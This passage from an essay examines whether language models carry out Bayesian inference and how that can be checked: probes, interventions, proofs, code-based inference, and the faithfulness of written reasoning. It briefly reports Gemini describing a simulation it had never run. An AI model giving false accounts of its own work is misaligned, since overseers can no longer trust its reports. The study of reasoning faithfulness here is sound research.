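Other experiments give less support to a single Bayesian mechanism. Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with known algorithms on 75 processes, and no algorithm matched the models in every case. They also found information in early layers that later layers bypassed. A researcher using only a probe would have counted that information as part of the computation. In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues found a direction inside several models that tracks how uncertain their predictions are. When they removed it from Pythia-410M, a small open model, its Bayesian-like behaviour did not get proportionally worse. They concluded that the direction is more like a readout of uncertainty than a part the computation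 depends on.

Such checks are harder to do on ordinary text than on strings of letters. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents inside a pretrained language model. Such a shape can represent a mixture of beliefs, but it can also appear by accident when several internal features each cover a different part of a topic. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Beliefs may also lie on curved surfaces, as *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports for beliefs about an average and a spread. An edit along a straight line can then change more than the experimenter intended.

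Shai and colleagues expect real language to have more hidden states than a network has internal dimensions. A network would then have to compress its beliefs, and nobody could calculate the correct ones for comparison. The largest current models are therefore hard to check partly because access to the weights is limited, but mostly because researchers don't know what to look for. The experiments show that networks can learn to represent something close to a posterior, but not that a frontier model does so when asked about a medical diagnosis.

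### What a proof would cost

Interventions, like ordinary tests, cover only the inputs tried, while a proof could cover every possible input. The most direct proof is to run the network on each one and check the answer. In the secret-code task, about 3 × 10³⁶ sequences can come before the last prediction, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 10²⁰ years.

A compact proof would replace most of these checks with an argument about the weights. If someone could prove that the network treats all symbols and all orders alike, 19 cases would be enough, one for each possible number of pairs already shown. But a trained network is only roughly symmetrical. The directions it gives to different symbols are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. The proof would have to bound the worst effect of every deviation and carry those bounds through six layers, which could make the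 final guarantee too loose to be useful. Checking more cases separately could tighten the guarantee, but it would make the proof longer.

How much work a proof takes therefore depends on how well people understand the network. Dai and colleagues matched the learned weights of a one-layer network to a known formula. A compact proof needs this kind of understanding, although it would also have to show that the small remaining differences have only a limited effect. A large language model has too many possible prompts for the direct method. Researchers would also need an exact statement of what to prove, which is available for a secret code but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

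### Inference written as code

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by moving the inference out of the network. A model that can use a tool such as Python can write a program for an ordinary computer to run, and a person or other software can check the code. For the factory alarm, the program would contain three numbers and a division. A reader can confirm that it applies Bayes' rule even if the developer keeps the model's weights secret.

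Checking the code establishes that the steps are valid, but they may still start from a false premise. Suppose that, according to a maintenance report, 9% of alarms are false. Then 91% of alarms come from faulty machines, so the probability of a fault when an alarm goes off is 91%. But the model might enter 9% as the false-alarm rate, which is the share of fault-free machines whose alarm goes off, and the program would then correctly calculate a probability of 9.2% from the wrong input.

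The system in *From Events to Reasoning* (2026) checks objects, units, times and exceptions before it applies each rule. According to the paper, these checks can't detect a wrong interpretation already stored as a fact unless other evidence conflicts with it. Long chains of rules raise a similar problem. According to *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026), a system can soundly chain rules it learned separately, provided the rules stay true in the situations that arise along the way. For example, if one rule singles out old machines, a later rule learned from new machines may fail for them.

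Someone also has to make sure that the program's answer determines what the system does. Sun and colleagues trained models that gave good probabilities but made decisions that depended little on them. A developer can prevent this by having the program also choose the action, using penalties that a user has entered.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Current reasoning models write far more prose than code before they answer. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch warn against reading this text as a record of the computation, citing several studies which conclude that it need not match what led to the answer. They also cite 2026 work by d'Aliberti and Ribeiro on the moments when a model seems to notice a mistake and change course. These moments may be rarer and less important than people had thought, and may reflect unstable inference more than real self-correction. The mismatch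 between text and computation was clear in the ProteinWorld experiment, where Gemini described a simulation it had never run.

The written reasoning can still affect the answer. In a simpler version of the same task, Gemma reached the correct posterior only after writing out its reasoning. An experimenter can test a step by changing it and having the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the step was probably unnecessary. If it changes, the step had an influence, though other computation may have mattered too. Another possible test uses the benchmark *A2RBench*, in which models state the rule they have inferred. An experimenter could apply the stated rule to new examples and check whether the results match the model's own answers.

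All these tests compare inputs with outputs. According to the abstract of a talk, *“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, most research on whether written reasoning is faithful takes this behavioural approach. Philosophers have usually also required that a thinker draw the conclusion because of how it interprets the evidence. To establish that for a language model, researchers would need to carry out the kind of intervention that Balcells and colleagues did, but on text whose correct interpretation nobody can write down as three probabilities.

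A model's written reasoning is more dependable as an argument for its answer than as a record of how the model reached it. Someone who checks every step of a derivation and finds no mistake has a good reason to accept the result, just as a mathematician can accept a proof without knowing how its author thought of it. But checking the derivation can't reveal a hypothesis that the model left out, and it does little to predict how the model will handle the next problem.
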